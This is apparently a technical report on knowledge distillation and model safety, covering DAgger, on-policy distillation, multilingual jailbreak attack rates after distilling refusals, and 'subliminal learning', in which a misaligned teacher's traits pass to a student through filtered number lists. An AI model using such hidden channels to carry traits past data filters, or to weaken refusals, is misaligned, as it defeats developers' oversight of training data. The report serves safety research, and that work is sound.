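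Linear growth is still a weak guarantee when a single error can cause the harm. If errors are independent, a student with an error rate of 0.001 per step on its own states makes at least one error in 63% of thousand-step runs. By the same calculation, keeping the probability of any error in such a run below one in 10,000 would require an error rate of one in ten million per step. This calculation counts all errors equally, although most are harmless changes of wording.

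### Training on the student's own states

Nobody knows which states a student will reach until it exists, and further training changes them. Ross and colleagues' solution, dataset aggregation or DAgger, is a loop:

1. The teacher does the task, and the developer trains a first student on the record.
2. The student does the task, and the developer records the states it reaches.
3. For each of those states, the teacher supplies the action it would take there.
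4. The developer adds these examples to all the earlier ones and trains a new student on the whole collection.
5. The developer repeats steps 2 to 4, then keeps whichever student does best in a validation run.

A student that opens with "Sure" in one round is therefore shown in the next how the teacher would continue from "Sure". Ross and colleagues proved that after a number of rounds roughly proportional to $T$, at least one of the students makes errors on its own states at close to the lowest rate any single student could achieve on all the collected states. That lowest rate may be well above 0.001, because the collection includes states that early students reached by making mistakes. The contrast between 1 error and 1,000 assumes that the student learns those states as well as it learned the teacher's. The proof also assumes a strongly convex loss, one shaped like a bowl with a single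 lowest point, which neural networks generally don't have.

DAgger beat earlier methods at steering a car in the racing game Super Tux Kart and at playing Super Mario Bros. It suits language-model agents less well. *Student-Centered Distillation Narrows the Agentic Gap Between Small and Large LLMs* (2025) argues that DAgger relies entirely on the teacher and has it correct every step, although many of an agent's actions can be judged right or wrong only later. Its proposed method finds the first error in a student's run and concentrates training on that point. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) describes an older variant, AggreVaTe, in which the student starts a run and the teacher takes over partway, much like the imaginary runs in the proof.

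On-policy distillation applies DAgger's idea to the writing of text. In the version that Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* sets out, building on *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2023), each round has three steps:

1. The student writes replies to a batch of prompts.
2. The teacher reads each reply in a single pass and computes the log probability of every token in it.
3. A reinforcement-learning update raises or lowers each token's probability according to its score, the teacher's log probability minus the student's.

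The updated student then writes the next batch. The expensive model only reads, which keeps the cost down.

Each token's score doesn't depend on the tokens that come after it. Thinking Machines Lab gives the example of a student that treats a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as pure arithmetic and doesn't account for melting. The teacher penalized the words that began the wrong line of reasoning but not the wrong final answer, which was predictable from the text before it. The same could happen when the student opens its reply with "Sure". If the teacher would also be likely to continue from that opening with a recipe, training makes "Sure" rarer but does little to teach the student to recover from it, because the student can learn recovery only from a teacher that would itself recover.

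An experiment in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* suggests that teachers tend to favor continuations that match what the student has already written. The teacher was told to reason in Spanish. Its students switched almost completely to Spanish, except those trained on their own text with the reverse KL divergence, which mostly stayed in English. The proposed explanation is that when a student had begun in English, the teacher still gave English continuations a fairly high probability.

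### How much on-policy training gains

Fu, Huang and colleagues list Qwen3, MiMo-V2-Flash and GLM-5 among the language models whose developers have reported using on-policy distillation, and the published gains are large. Thinking Machines Lab quotes the Qwen team's results on AIME'24, a set of competition mathematics problems. A student scored 55.0% after distillation on fixed data and 74.4% after the team added on-policy distillation, which took 1,800 GPU hours. Adding reinforcement learning instead took 17,920 GPU hours and gave 67.6%. In the lab's own replication, sequence distillation on 400,000 prompts brought a student to 60%, and about 150 on-policy updates, using some 77,000 prompts, raised it to 70%. The lab extrapolated that sequence distillation alone would need about 2 million prompts to reach 70%. In both cases the student had already been trained with the other kind of distillation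 before on-policy training began, so neither result directly compares the two methods.

*On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* makes a controlled comparison between training on text the student wrote and text the teacher wrote. The researchers distilled 8-billion-parameter Llama teachers into 1-billion-parameter students on medical, scientific and arithmetic reasoning, with 150 updates and three random seeds for each setting. They also varied the direction of the KL divergence and the learning rate, and kept the rest fixed. The best average accuracy was 72% with the student's text and 73% with the teacher's. In the main experiments, students that trained on the teacher's text also matched the teacher's probabilities for every possible token, which gave them more information than sequence distillation would. A repeat that used only sampled tokens showed broadly the same pattern.

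The teacher's answers in these tasks averaged only 94 to 135 tokens, which leaves little room for errors to compound. An on-policy student did best on mathematics problems with answers averaging 622 tokens, though each setting was run only once. On-policy training also raised accuracy by 10 to 15% when students trained on an arithmetic puzzle with three numbers were tested on a harder version with four. This is some evidence that the benefit extends to new prompts, at least within one kind of task. None of these results measure refusals, which may transfer differently from problem-solving ability.

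### When the teacher's own text is enough

Training on the teacher's text works well even though errors can grow with $T^2$. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) attributes much of this success to the loss. Ross and Bagnell count mistakes, but language models train on the log loss, which is the cross-entropy with the teacher's token as the correct answer. The student that always errs at the first step has a tiny error rate but an enormous log loss at that step.

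Per-token divergences add up along the teacher's text, so 0.001 nats per token comes to 0.5 nats over a 500-token reply. If the teacher always gives the same reply to the same message, the student writes that whole reply word for word with a probability of at least $e^{-0.5}$, or about 61%. For a teacher whose replies vary, Pinsker's inequality limits the difference between the student's and the teacher's rates of unsafe replies to 50 percentage points. Both figures are for text that the student writes by itself.

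The adding up does not remove the $T^2$ growth if the divergence per token stays the same. At 1,000 tokens the total is 1 nat, the chance of a word-for-word match can fall to 37%, and a student that goes wrong has more text left in which to do damage. What Foster and colleagues proved is that the error over a whole run need not grow with its length when the number of demonstrations is fixed, because longer demonstrations also carry more information. For a teacher that always acts the same way in the same state, the student's extra cost is, with probability $1-\delta$, at most

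$$8R\,\frac{\ln(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of demonstrations, $|\Pi|$ is the number of different students that training chooses among, and $R$ is the largest possible total penalty for a run. If each step can add a penalty of 1, $R$ equals $T$ and the limit grows in proportion to $T$. With 200,000 demonstrations, a million possible students and 95% confidence, the limit is 0.7 errors in 1,000 steps and 1.4 in 2,000. A network with a billion 16-bit weights has vastly more than a million possible settings. If each setting counts as a different student, the limit is far too large to be useful.

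The result holds only if one of the possible students matches the teacher exactly and training finds the student with the lowest loss. The student must also use the same weights at every step, as today's language models do, because otherwise $\ln|\Pi|$ itself grows with $T$. If the teacher acts partly at random, avoiding the $T^2$ growth also requires that no single action changes the final outcome much. Otherwise, some tasks need a number of demonstrations that grows with $T^2$, even for methods like DAgger.

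Foster and colleagues gave students the same network design as their teachers and found that sequence length had little effect on errors in a simulated walking task and an Atari game. Errors did increase with length in a language task that involved closing brackets in the right order, apparently because longer sequences required a more complex network.

Distillation usually breaks the first condition because the student is deliberately made smaller. In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) studied students that cannot fully represent their teachers. They constructed cases in which a good student exists, but next-token training picks one whose error is larger by a factor proportional to the length of the text. They also proved that no method that sums a separate loss for each token, including the losses used in DAgger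 and its relatives, can avoid such a factor in general. Experiments in *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) are consistent with these results. Error grew strongly with length under behaviour cloning and less under DAgger, and a comparison with Foster and colleagues' tests suggested that the student's limitations caused this more than a shortage of data did.

On-policy training has a clearer advantage when the teacher makes occasional mistakes that the student is meant to avoid. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* that the number of demonstrations behaviour cloning needs can then grow exponentially with length. If 1% of the teacher's steps are noise, the growth factor is about 155 at 500 steps and 24,000 at 1,000. For a variant of on-policy distillation, the number of rounds needed grows only with $T^2$, provided the learner knows what the noise looks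 like.

### New prompts and new environments

The states a student reaches depend on the starting prompt, the student's own choices, and what the customer or software sends back. On-policy training accounts only for changes in the student's choices, so an error rate on the student's own states applies only to runs that start from the training prompts in the training environment. It would not cover a conversation that opens in Welsh, for example, if none of the training prompts were in Welsh.

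Even long English conversations take extra work to cover. If the shop's owners replay recorded customer messages, each one responds to what the teacher said and may make no sense after the student's reply. The owners need people or another model to play the customer, and the student then trains on the conversations those stand-ins produce.

The refund software poses a similar problem. Say the owners train the student with a simulated version, and the real software returns something unlike the simulation at 1% of steps. If these mismatches are independent, 63% of 100-step runs include at least one. After a mismatch, the student is in a state that no training run reached, and its errors can build up from there as they did under behaviour cloning. The owners can repeat the training loop with the real software once they have it, or let the student query the teacher while it works, which requires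 keeping the large model running.

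## What happens to refusals, truthfulness and errors in distilled models

The limits in the last two sections concern how badly a student could behave. Researchers have also studied actual behavior by measuring how often a student gives its teacher's answer on new inputs, and how often a model gives unsafe help before and after distillation.

### How closely students match their teachers

A student can be accurate without faithfully copying its teacher, because each may have learned the right answers from the data. Stanton and colleagues raised this problem in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021). As Shubham, Vyas and colleagues summarise it in *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models* (2026), a student can do well on new data while its probabilities still differ substantially from its teacher's, and the transfer set and training procedure strongly influence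 how closely the two match. Mason-Williams and colleagues cite another result from the 2021 paper, that a student can gain accuracy even from a teacher with random weights. Such a teacher has no knowledge to pass on, so the gain must come from something else in the procedure.

Mason-Williams and colleagues trained 4,189 models to separate copying from other effects. Most had the same design and starting weights as the teacher, so they could in principle match it exactly. The distilled students were compared with two controls. One control learned from the correct labels alone, with the examples in a different order from the teacher's. The other went through distillation with uninformative targets that gave every class the same probability. If the distilled students agree with the teacher more than both controls do, the extra agreement should come from the teacher's answers.

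The table gives the percentage of test inputs on which a model's top answer differed from the teacher's. Each figure is an average over ten runs with one teacher, and the last column shows the useless-target control at its best setting.

| Task | Distilled student | Labels only | Useless targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 4.2 | 4.5 | 4.2 |
| Photographs | 15.1 | 15.3 | 19.0 |
| Photographs, teacher trained on distorted copies | 13.6 | 19.6 | 19.5 |
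| Spoken commands | 11.4 | 14.4 | 12.5 |
| Next character in Shakespeare | 18.2 | 24.6 | 24.2 |

On house numbers and ordinary photographs, the distilled student was hardly closer to the teacher than a network trained without the teacher's answers. Copying was stronger in the other three rows. The researchers link the difference to how closely the teacher fits its training data, since the teacher's answers add little to the labels when it gives the labelled answer with near certainty. Useless targets also produced the most accurate models for house numbers, photographs and speech, beating the distilled students by up to 1.3 percentage points. These targets work like label smoothing, a standard way to discourage overconfidence, so some of the benefit that people credit to the teacher probably comes from the same smoothing effect.

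These figures also show how loose a guarantee based on fidelity can be. The house-number teacher was wrong on 4.8% of the test images and the student disagreed with it on 4.2%, so the student could have been wrong on at most 9.0%. It was wrong on 4.6%, about half that limit, because when the two disagreed, the student was right and the teacher wrong about as often as the reverse.

Mason-Williams and colleagues were most concerned that distillation raised students' agreement with the teacher more on its errors than on its correct answers. On the Shakespeare text, agreement rose by just over 2 percentage points when the teacher predicted the right character and by up to 10 points when it predicted the wrong one. With the photograph teacher trained on distorted copies, agreement on errors rose by about 12 points, far more than agreement on correct answers. The effect was stronger in larger students.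 When the researchers widened the Shakespeare student from a tenth of the teacher's width to its full width, the gain on correct answers grew about 2.4 times and the gain on errors more than five times.

Part of this asymmetry is unavoidable. If two unrelated networks are each right on 95% of house numbers, both must be right on at least 90%. Each is therefore already right on at least 94.7% of the numbers the other gets right, and distillation can add at most 5.3 points there. The two networks need not share any errors, so distillation has far more room to increase agreement on those. The asymmetry therefore shows that distillation doesn't filter out mistakes, but it doesn't show that students prefer them. If the shop's large model complied with a disguised request for the gas, and its reply is in the transfer set, the student may well learn to comply too. In a separate experiment, the researchers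 planted a specific error in a teacher and the student learned it.

Even on fresh data from the same source as the training data, the students in all these tests disagreed with their teachers on 4% to 18% of inputs. Students smaller than their teachers did no better. A student trained on Shakespeare, with half its teacher's width, disagreed with the teacher on 21.4% of characters, compared with 25.2% for the same network trained on labels.

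### Which features of the input the student relies on

Two models can also agree on familiar inputs for different reasons. *What Mechanisms Does Knowledge Distillation Distill?*, by Wu, Lubana and colleagues, defines a model's mechanism by which changes to an input leave its answer the same. If a model's answer changes with the shape of the object in a picture but not with the background, its mechanism is to use the shape. On this definition, distillation has transferred the teacher's knowledge only if the student's answers respond to such changes as the teacher's do.

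Researchers built pictures with up to three clues to the correct class: a photograph of an object, an image of a piece of clothing joined to it, and a small box of random pixels whose position depended on the class. Each clue could be informative or not, which gave seven kinds of dataset with at least one informative clue. They trained teachers on each kind, distilled each teacher into students using each kind, for 49 combinations, and then tested which clues the students used.

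When the box was informative in both the teacher's data and the transfer set, students trained in the standard way learned to rely on the box and ignored the photograph and the clothing, as their teachers had. A student could also learn to use the clothing, even though its teacher never had, if the clothing and the box were correlated in the transfer set. The teacher classified each picture correctly from the box, so its answers also matched the clothing.

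In the shop, the simplest clue for when to refuse may be the English wording of a request for the gas. A student model that relies on that wording may not refuse the same request in Welsh.

Wu and colleagues tried two alternatives to the standard loss. Jacobian matching also penalises differences in how the two models' outputs respond to tiny changes in the input, and contrastive distillation trains the student so that its internal representation of each picture carries information about the teacher's. Both methods often brought the student closer to the teacher or made it less dependent on the simplest clue, but neither transferred every mechanism.

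### Distilling another model's refusals

Safety training often works less well outside English, so a developer might hope to pass on a strong model's refusals in many languages at once. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*. The teacher was o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, and the students were three small open models that already had safety training. The researchers collected o1-mini's replies to about 28,000 harmful prompts in ten languages and fine-tuned the students on them. They then tested the students on MultiJail, which contains 315 harmful questions in each of ten languages. GPT-4o judged each reply safe, unsafe or invalid (irrelevant or not a natural sentence).

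The table gives the percentage of unsafe replies. The teacher's own figure was 3.1%.

| Student | Before distillation | After training on all replies | After training on simple refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 12.5 | 13.9 | 5.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 5.0 | 21.6 | 12.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7 | 8.3 | 4.0 |

All three students became less safe after training on a safer model's replies. When the researchers repeated the training with other random seeds, the increases for Gemma and Qwen persisted, but Llama's was too small to distinguish from chance. The training had updated only a small number of weights, equal to about 0.5% of each model's total. Updating all of Gemma's weights gave 19.8%, so the
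small number of updated weights wasn't the cause. Three larger models, with 12 to 14 billion parameters, also got worse, by 0.9 to 8.4 percentage points.

The last column suggests that the content of the replies matters. A judge model classed 57% of o1-mini's replies as simple refusals and 33% as "boundary" replies, which engage with a sensitive request but stay harmless. When the students trained only on the simple refusals, Llama and Qwen ended up safer than they had started, and Gemma's increase shrank from 16.6 points to 7. A student may learn from boundary replies to engage with sensitive requests without learning where the teacher stops. But leaving them out also made the transfer set smaller and more uniform, so this experiment doesn't isolate the cause. The remedy would also be awkward for the shop, because its owners want the student to give boundary replies, such as telling a customer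 which two bottles to keep apart.

Zhang and colleagues suggest two further causes. Distillation may magnify the teacher's own weaknesses, though the experiments offer little direct evidence of this. The new training may also have overwritten abilities the students already had. As evidence of overwriting, the researchers cite GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, on which Llama's score fell from 70.4% to 62.6% and Qwen's from 92.1% to 87.5%. Training on simple refusals alone lowered the scores by nearly the same amounts.

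Mathematics scores can also drop when the transfer set has nothing to do with harmful requests. Fine-tuning a model on another model's answers to ordinary chat questions sometimes sharply lowers its scores on hard mathematics but hardly affects its multiple-choice results, even if the other model is more capable. The student seems to pick up a style of reasoning that it isn't good at. A little training on answers it wrote before the distillation usually recovers most of the loss, which suggests that it still had the ability. Even so, the shop's owners could damage the model's performance on a skill that none of their 200,000 messages involves, and they would find out only if they tested for it.

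### Self-distillation and languages held out of training

*Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite result, using the same model as teacher and student. Many models refuse harmful questions well in English but poorly in languages such as Javanese. For each harmful question, the student receives only the Javanese version, while the teacher receives both the Javanese and English versions, with an instruction to reason in English and answer in Javanese. Training moves the student's next-token probabilities towards the teacher's, so the model learns to respond to the Javanese version alone as it already could when given both. Nobody has to write example replies for the training.

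This training gives a token a high weight if the teacher is confident about what should come next and the student assigns the teacher's preferred token a low probability. The words that begin a refusal often meet both conditions. The weighting helped, but most of the improvement came without it. For Llama-3-8B, the average attack success rate on MultiJail fell from 21.2% to 3.3% with equal weights and to 2.0% with these weights.

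The harmful training questions came from the collection Zhang and colleagues used, but only in English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali, so the transfer set lacked six of MultiJail's ten languages. The table shows attack success rates in those six, in percent. "Written replies" means ordinary fine-tuning on safe replies, and "self-distilled" means the on-policy version.

| Language | Llama-3-8B before | Written replies | Self-distilled | Qwen3-8B before | Written replies | Self-distilled |
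|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 22.5 | 3.5 | 1.3 | 14.0 | 6.0 | 1.9 |
| Vietnamese | 13.7 | 2.9 | 1.6 | 10.5 | 4.8 | 1.0 |
| Korean | 17.5 | 4.8 | 1.3 | 13.3 | 5.7 | 2.2 |
| Thai | 10.8 | 0.6 | 1.9 | 9.5 | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| Swahili | 69.5 | 50.8 | 4.1 | 94.9 | 96.2 | 67.6 |
| Javanese | 39.4 | 6.3 | 5.1 | 19.7 | 35.9 | 16.8 |

Self-distillation lowered the rate of successful attacks in every held-out language for both models. Qwen's rate in Swahili stayed high mainly because the model writes Swahili badly and Qin and colleagues count invalid replies as successful attacks. In the version that trains on the teacher's text, Qwen's rate in Swahili was 63.8%, of which 57.1 points were invalid replies and 6.7 were unsafe ones. Averages over languages can be misleading for the same reason. The self-distilled Qwen averaged 10.0% over all ten languages, and Swahili alone contributed 6.8 points.

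The "written replies" columns suggest that a model can learn safety from another model, not just from itself. Those students trained on safe text that the researchers had obtained with GPT-4o, much as Zhang and colleagues' students trained on text from o1-mini. Their average attack success rate over all ten languages fell from 21.2% to 8.5% for Llama and from 21.7% to 17.1% for Qwen. Self-distillation worked about as well on the teacher's text as on the student's own, so training on the student's own text doesn't explain its success.

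Studies count failures differently, which explains some of the conflict. Before any training, Qwen gave invalid replies to 87% of the Swahili questions in Zhang and colleagues' test. Distillation reduced that by about ten percentage points, and unsafe replies rose by a similar amount. Counting both kinds as failures would show almost no change. But for Llama, the repeated runs produced more invalid replies and no clear change in unsafe ones, so the same count would make distillation look worse.

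The content of the replies is the best-supported explanation, since removing boundary replies was enough to turn an increase into a decrease for two of the three student models. But the studies also used different numbers of languages and different training settings, and nobody has swapped the two sets of replies while keeping everything else the same.

Self-distillation was clearly better at preserving other abilities. Fine-tuning on written replies cut Llama's score on a multilingual knowledge test from 48.2% to 17.7%, while self-distillation left it at 48.2%. When Qin and colleagues gave the teacher a ready-made refusal instead of the English question and the reasoning instruction, the knowledge score fell to 18.6% and the average attack success rate was 11.6% rather than 2.0%. Without a knowledge test, a developer could mistake a badly damaged model for a safe one, because a model that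 can answer few questions can also give little dangerous help.

These results support the earlier guess that a student model fluent in Welsh may refuse in Welsh even if its transfer set had no Welsh. But the six languages were new only to the distillation, since the models had been trained on them earlier. The questions were also translations of ordinary harmful questions that the model could already refuse in English. Refund software or a sixty-message conversation would differ from the transfer set in more than language, so success in Korean is weak evidence of how a student would behave with either.

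An experiment by Qin and colleagues bears on iterated distillation, in which each student helps to form the next teacher. They normally kept the teacher's weights fixed, but in a variation on Qwen they moved the teacher's weights a small fraction of the way towards the student's at each update. With a fraction of 1%, the average attack success rate ended at 12.0%, compared with 10.0% for a fixed teacher. With 5%, it ended at 35.5%, above the 21.7% of the untrained model. This is an example of a teacher losing its safety by absorbing its student's faults, although the experiment was not a sequence of separate distillations and no human or amplified team checked the teacher along the way.

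### Truthfulness, ethics and repair

A student might keep refusing harmful requests and still become less truthful. Shubham and colleagues argue that this kind of loss is likely, because the transfer set may contain few examples that test truthfulness and a small student has limited capacity for behaviour that rarely affects its training loss. That is plausible, but they report scores only for the distilled students, before and after a repair, and not for their teachers, so readers can't tell whether distillation made the students less truthful, or by how much.

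The repair is for a developer who has a distilled model but not its original transfer set. It uses pairs of good and bad completions. For a question about the origin of fortune cookies, the good completion is San Francisco and the bad one is China. The developer also needs some unrelated text as a stand-in for the missing transfer set. The repair then changes the student's weights $\theta$ in a single step:

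$$\theta_{\text{repaired}} = \theta - \beta\,(G + \lambda I)^{-1}\,\nabla L_{\text{pref}}(\theta)$$

The loss $L_{\text{pref}}$ is low when the student strongly prefers the good completions. Its gradient $\nabla L_{\text{pref}}$ is the direction of weight change that raises the loss fastest, so subtracting it strengthens the preference. The matrix $G$ measures how much each change would alter the student's predictions on the stand-in text, and multiplying by the inverse shrinks the changes that would alter them most. The term $\lambda I$, a constant times the identity matrix, keeps the calculation stable, and $\beta$ sets the step size.

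Shubham and colleagues tested this on six students. Scores improved by 5% to 9% on everyday moral judgements and by 2% to 6% on truthfulness, while the students' ability to predict ordinary text worsened by less than 2%. These improvements are changes in a log-odds score, which compares the probabilities of good and bad completions, not changes in the share of questions a student would answer truthfully. For example, the truthfulness score of the largest GPT-2 student went from 6.29 to 5.99, where lower is better.

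The students were also small and old by current standards. Three were GPT-2 models, from a 2019 family, with at most 760 million parameters. The other three were early Qwen models with at most 1.2 billion. The test questions came from the same datasets as the repair examples, so the results apply to kinds of faults the developer already knows about, like the missing threes in Hinton and colleagues' experiment.

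### Safety after further training

Developers often train a distilled model further, for example on a shop's product range. This can weaken the model's refusals even if the new data contain nothing harmful. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (Shang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) investigated whether a distilled model can inherit resistance to this weakening from its teacher.

Their teacher was SafeLM-1.7B, whose developers built safety into its first and largest stage of training. The developers rewrote moderately unsafe web pages as safe explanations and turned highly unsafe ones into refusals and educational articles. The model keeps its refusals well but isn't very capable. After instruction training, it averages 27.4% on four general tests. SmolLM2-1.7B, an ordinary model of the same size and design, averages 48.0% after the same instruction and safety training.

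Shang and colleagues used SmolLM2 as the student and applied on-policy distillation to prompts from the teacher's safety data. They also trained the student on ordinary instruction and safety examples to preserve its other abilities. They then measured its attack success rate on four sets of harmful requests before and after fine-tuning it on GSM8K's mathematics problems.

| Model | Before mathematics training (%) | After (%) |
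|---|---|---|
| SafeLM, with the usual safety training | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| SmolLM2, usual safety training only | 2.58 | 14.16 |
| SmolLM2, on-policy distillation from an ordinary safety-trained teacher | 1.78 | 15.82 |
| SmolLM2, distillation on SafeLM's own text | 0.31 | 15.47 |
| SmolLM2, on-policy distillation from SafeLM | 0.16 | 5.16 |

Right after distillation, SafeLM's two student models looked equally safe, with attack success rates of 0.31% and 0.16%. After both had the same harmless mathematics training, one gave unsafe help three times as often as the other. Testing them on these requests before that training would have given almost no basis for choosing between them.

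The comparison with the ordinary safety-trained teacher shows that on-policy training wasn't enough by itself. The student needed both the specially pretrained teacher and that teacher's guidance on the student's own text. Shang and colleagues credit the usual advantage of on-policy training, that the teacher corrects the student's own mistakes. In support, they found that in places where the original SmolLM2 had written harmful words, on-policy distillation reduced the probability of those words far more than training on the teacher's text did.

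The protection was incomplete. The on-policy student kept its general ability, averaging 48.2% on the four tests, but its attack success rate after mathematics training was still more than six times the teacher's. Larger students from another model family benefited less from distillation. After mathematics training, Llama-3-8B's attack success rate was 11.9% with distillation and 16.7% with the usual safety training alone, and the distilled version did slightly worse on one of the four sets of requests.

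The researchers also mixed harmful examples into the mathematics data and tested the models on a different set of harmful questions. With no harmful examples, the distilled SmolLM2 gave unsafe help on 21.4% of these questions and its conventionally trained counterpart on 38.4%. With 10% harmful examples, the figures were 51.0% and 57.4%. At 20% and above, the two models differed little, although SafeLM, the teacher, was still at 23.2% when a fifth of the data was harmful. Distillation had transferred the teacher's refusals more completely than their resistance to retraining.

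All this evidence comes from a single safety-pretrained language model, because few such models exist. Shang and colleagues also used this text-only model to teach a student that can process images, Qwen2.5-VL-3B. After the student was fine-tuned on science questions, harmful prompts with images succeeded against it 8.8% of the time, up from zero, compared with 33.3% for a version that had only conventional safety training. But the student had trained on image safety examples, so images were new only to the teacher.

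## What passes to the student beyond the visible training text

Before training the student, the shop's owners could read all 200,000 of the teacher's replies and delete anything harmful, but they still wouldn't know everything the student would learn from the rest. In 2025 Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues reported that a student can pick up a trait of its teacher from text that seems unrelated to it. They called this subliminal learning, and *Nature* published the work in 2026 as *Language Models Transmit Behavioural Traits Through Hidden Signals in Data*. The effect could help a safety guarantee if the student acquires its teacher's caution about situations that the transfer set leaves out, or hurt it if the student acquires a fault that nobody can find in the training text.

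### A preference for owls

Cloud and colleagues used a system prompt, an instruction that precedes every conversation, to tell GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, that it loved owls and thought about them all the time. They then asked this model, the teacher, to continue lists of random numbers. From 30,000 replies they discarded everything that wasn't a plain list of numbers and kept 10,000 of the rest. They trained the student, a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano without the prompt, on these lists and then asked it about its favourite animal.

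The researchers repeated this with other animals and with trees. Students named the teacher's favourite more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% when the teacher had no favourite, according to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026). The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote computer code or step-by-step reasoning instead of numbers. A student trained on numbers from a misaligned teacher produced harmful outputs, even though the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

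Several checks suggest that the effect does not come from something the filter missed. The researchers read many of the examples and asked language models to look for hidden traits in them, and neither method reliably found any. Putting the numbers in a model's prompt instead of training on them did not pass on the trait either. The best evidence is that the numbers affect only one model. Lists from GPT-4.1 nano did not change the preferences of Qwen2.5, an Alibaba model, or even those of the larger GPT-4.1 models, which divide text into the same tokens. If the lists had contained an ordinary message about owls, another capable model should have been able to learn from it too.

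The transfer depends on the teacher and student starting from the same base model, with the same trained weights. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) also found much weaker transfer between different models than between copies of the same model. Some traits do not pass even between copies. Cloud and colleagues failed to transmit wealth-seeking, and most of the traits they did transmit were as simple as a favourite animal.

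### A theorem about inputs outside the training

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps explain why the shared start matters. Let $\theta_0$ be the weights from which teacher and student both start, and let $\Delta$ be the small change that further training made to the teacher's weights. The student then takes one training step to match the teacher's outputs on any set of inputs.

Write $f(\theta)$ for the list of outputs that a model with weights $\theta$ gives on those inputs. For a small change in the weights,

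$$f(\theta_0+\Delta) \approx f(\theta_0) + J\Delta$$

where the matrix $J$ records how much each output changes per unit change in each weight. The difference that the student has to learn is therefore $J\Delta$. If the loss is half the squared difference between the two models' outputs, gradient descent with step size $\eta$ changes the student's weights by

$$\delta = \eta\, J^{\top} J \Delta$$

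To see whether this takes the student towards the teacher, multiply the matching entries of $\Delta$ and $\delta$ and add up the results. This is their inner product, and it is positive when the two changes point partly in the same direction:

$$\Delta \cdot \delta \;=\; \eta\, \Delta^{\top} J^{\top} J \Delta \;=\; \eta\, \|J\Delta\|^2 \;\ge\; 0$$

A squared length can't be negative, so a training step never moves the student away from the teacher. Replacing the squared difference with the KL divergence changes how much each output counts, but not the sign.

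Now suppose that the teacher got its $\Delta$ from one small gradient step of size $\epsilon$ on some loss $L$, so that $\Delta = -\epsilon\nabla L(\theta_0)$. To a first approximation, the student's step changes $L$ by

$$\nabla L \cdot \delta \;=\; -\frac{\eta}{\epsilon}\,\|J\Delta\|^2 \;\le\; 0$$

The student improves, or at least gets no worse, on $L$, the loss that trained the teacher. For example, $L$ could measure how poorly a model refuses gas requests in Welsh, while the student trains only on English questions about orders or on lists of numbers.

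The earlier premises for reaching unseen inputs mostly concerned how similar the new inputs are to the old ones. This theorem relies instead on where the student's weights started and how the teacher's weights moved from there, with no condition on similarity between inputs.

A model with two weights, $a$ and $b$, shows how large or small this effect can be. Both weights start at 0, and only $b$ affects how strongly the model tends to refuse in Welsh. Safety training raises the teacher's $b$ to 0.1 and leaves $a$ unchanged, so $\Delta = (0,\ 0.1)$.

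Suppose the model's output for an English question about an order is $a+b$, so $J = (1,\ 1)$. The teacher's output is 0.1 and the student's is 0, so $J\Delta = 0.1$. With $\eta = 0.5$, both of the student's weights move to 0.05. The inner product is $0.1 \times 0.05 = 0.005$, which equals $0.5 \times 0.1^2$. The student was never trained on a message in Welsh, but its tendency to refuse in Welsh has risen to half of the teacher's. More training on such English questions would not change this, because the student's output for them already matches the teacher's.

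If the output for the order question is $a$ alone, then $J = (1,\ 0)$ and $J\Delta = 0$. The teacher and student already give the same output for that question, so training doesn't change the student, and its tendency to refuse in Welsh stays at zero. The same was true in the earlier toy shop, where the Welsh weight had no influence on English messages. The theorem holds in both cases, since "at least zero" includes zero.

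In the first version of the model, the student's $a$ rose to 0.05 as a side effect, while the teacher's never changed. If $a$ alone controls how readily the assistant gives out customers' addresses, the student now gives them out more readily than the teacher does. The theorem covers only the loss that trained the teacher, so the student can move further from the teacher on any other measure.

The result is therefore a weak basis for a guarantee. It sets no minimum above zero on how much safety transfers. It covers only one small step by each model, and after thousands of steps the teacher's overall direction of change may no longer match the gradient of its loss at the start. It also assumes that the student matches the teacher's full outputs, whereas most of the experiments trained the student on sampled and filtered text. A more basic obstacle is that the two models must start with the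 same weights, which is impossible when the student is smaller than the teacher. The proof also applies to bad traits as well as good ones, so if $L$ rewarded the teacher for helping with poisonous gas, the student would move towards that too.

### From one step to many

*Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes the theorem as local, meaning that it holds near the shared start. Later in training, the student takes each step from a different point, where $J$ is also different. A teacher that has moved further from the start gives a stronger signal at first, but the student can keep fitting the teacher's outputs while most of the student's movement is unrelated to the hidden trait.

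Cloud and colleagues tested a longer training run on a small network that reads handwritten digits and has extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher learned to read digits, and a student with the same starting weights then learned to match only the meaningless outputs, on images that weren't digits. The student still learned to read digits. It was given none of the teacher's digit probabilities, whereas the student in Hinton and colleagues' experiment with the missing threes had the teacher's probabilities for "3" on other digits.

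*Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) reproduced the effect and measured the alignment at each step. The students averaged 55% accuracy, compared with about 10% for guessing, but individual runs ranged from 26% to 76%. About 78% of the steps that matched the meaningless outputs also reduced the digit-reading loss. The alignment wasn't positive on the other 22%, so the one-step result can't simply be applied repeatedly. The average alignment was only 0.0075, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle, so the student learned to read digits through many steps that were each almost irrelevant to the task.

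*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) gives one reason the alignment can be so small. If a network has many internal features but the student matches only a few outputs, those outputs depend on only a few combinations of the features, and most of the teacher's change doesn't affect them. In the notation above, $J\Delta$ is small even though $\Delta$ isn't.

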